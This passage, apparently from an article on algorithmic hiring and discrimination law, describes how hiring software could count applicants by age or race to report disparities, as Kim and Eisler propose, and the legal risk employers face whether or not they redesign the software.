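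Hiring is easier, because applicants can state their age or race on a separate form. The software can add one to a counter such as "50 or over, not advanced" and then erase the answer. But the employer has to choose the categories in advance. A counter that divides applicants at 50 would be little use to a 43-year-old suing under the US age discrimination statute, which covers people aged 40 and over.

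Such counters would supply the figures by group that Kim and Eisler want companies to report. Many American employers already report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workforce to the federal government. Kim and Eisler also warn that correcting a racial disparity may require taking race into account when redesigning the software, which US courts increasingly restrict. An employer that finds a gap in its figures could therefore be sued whether or not it changes the software.
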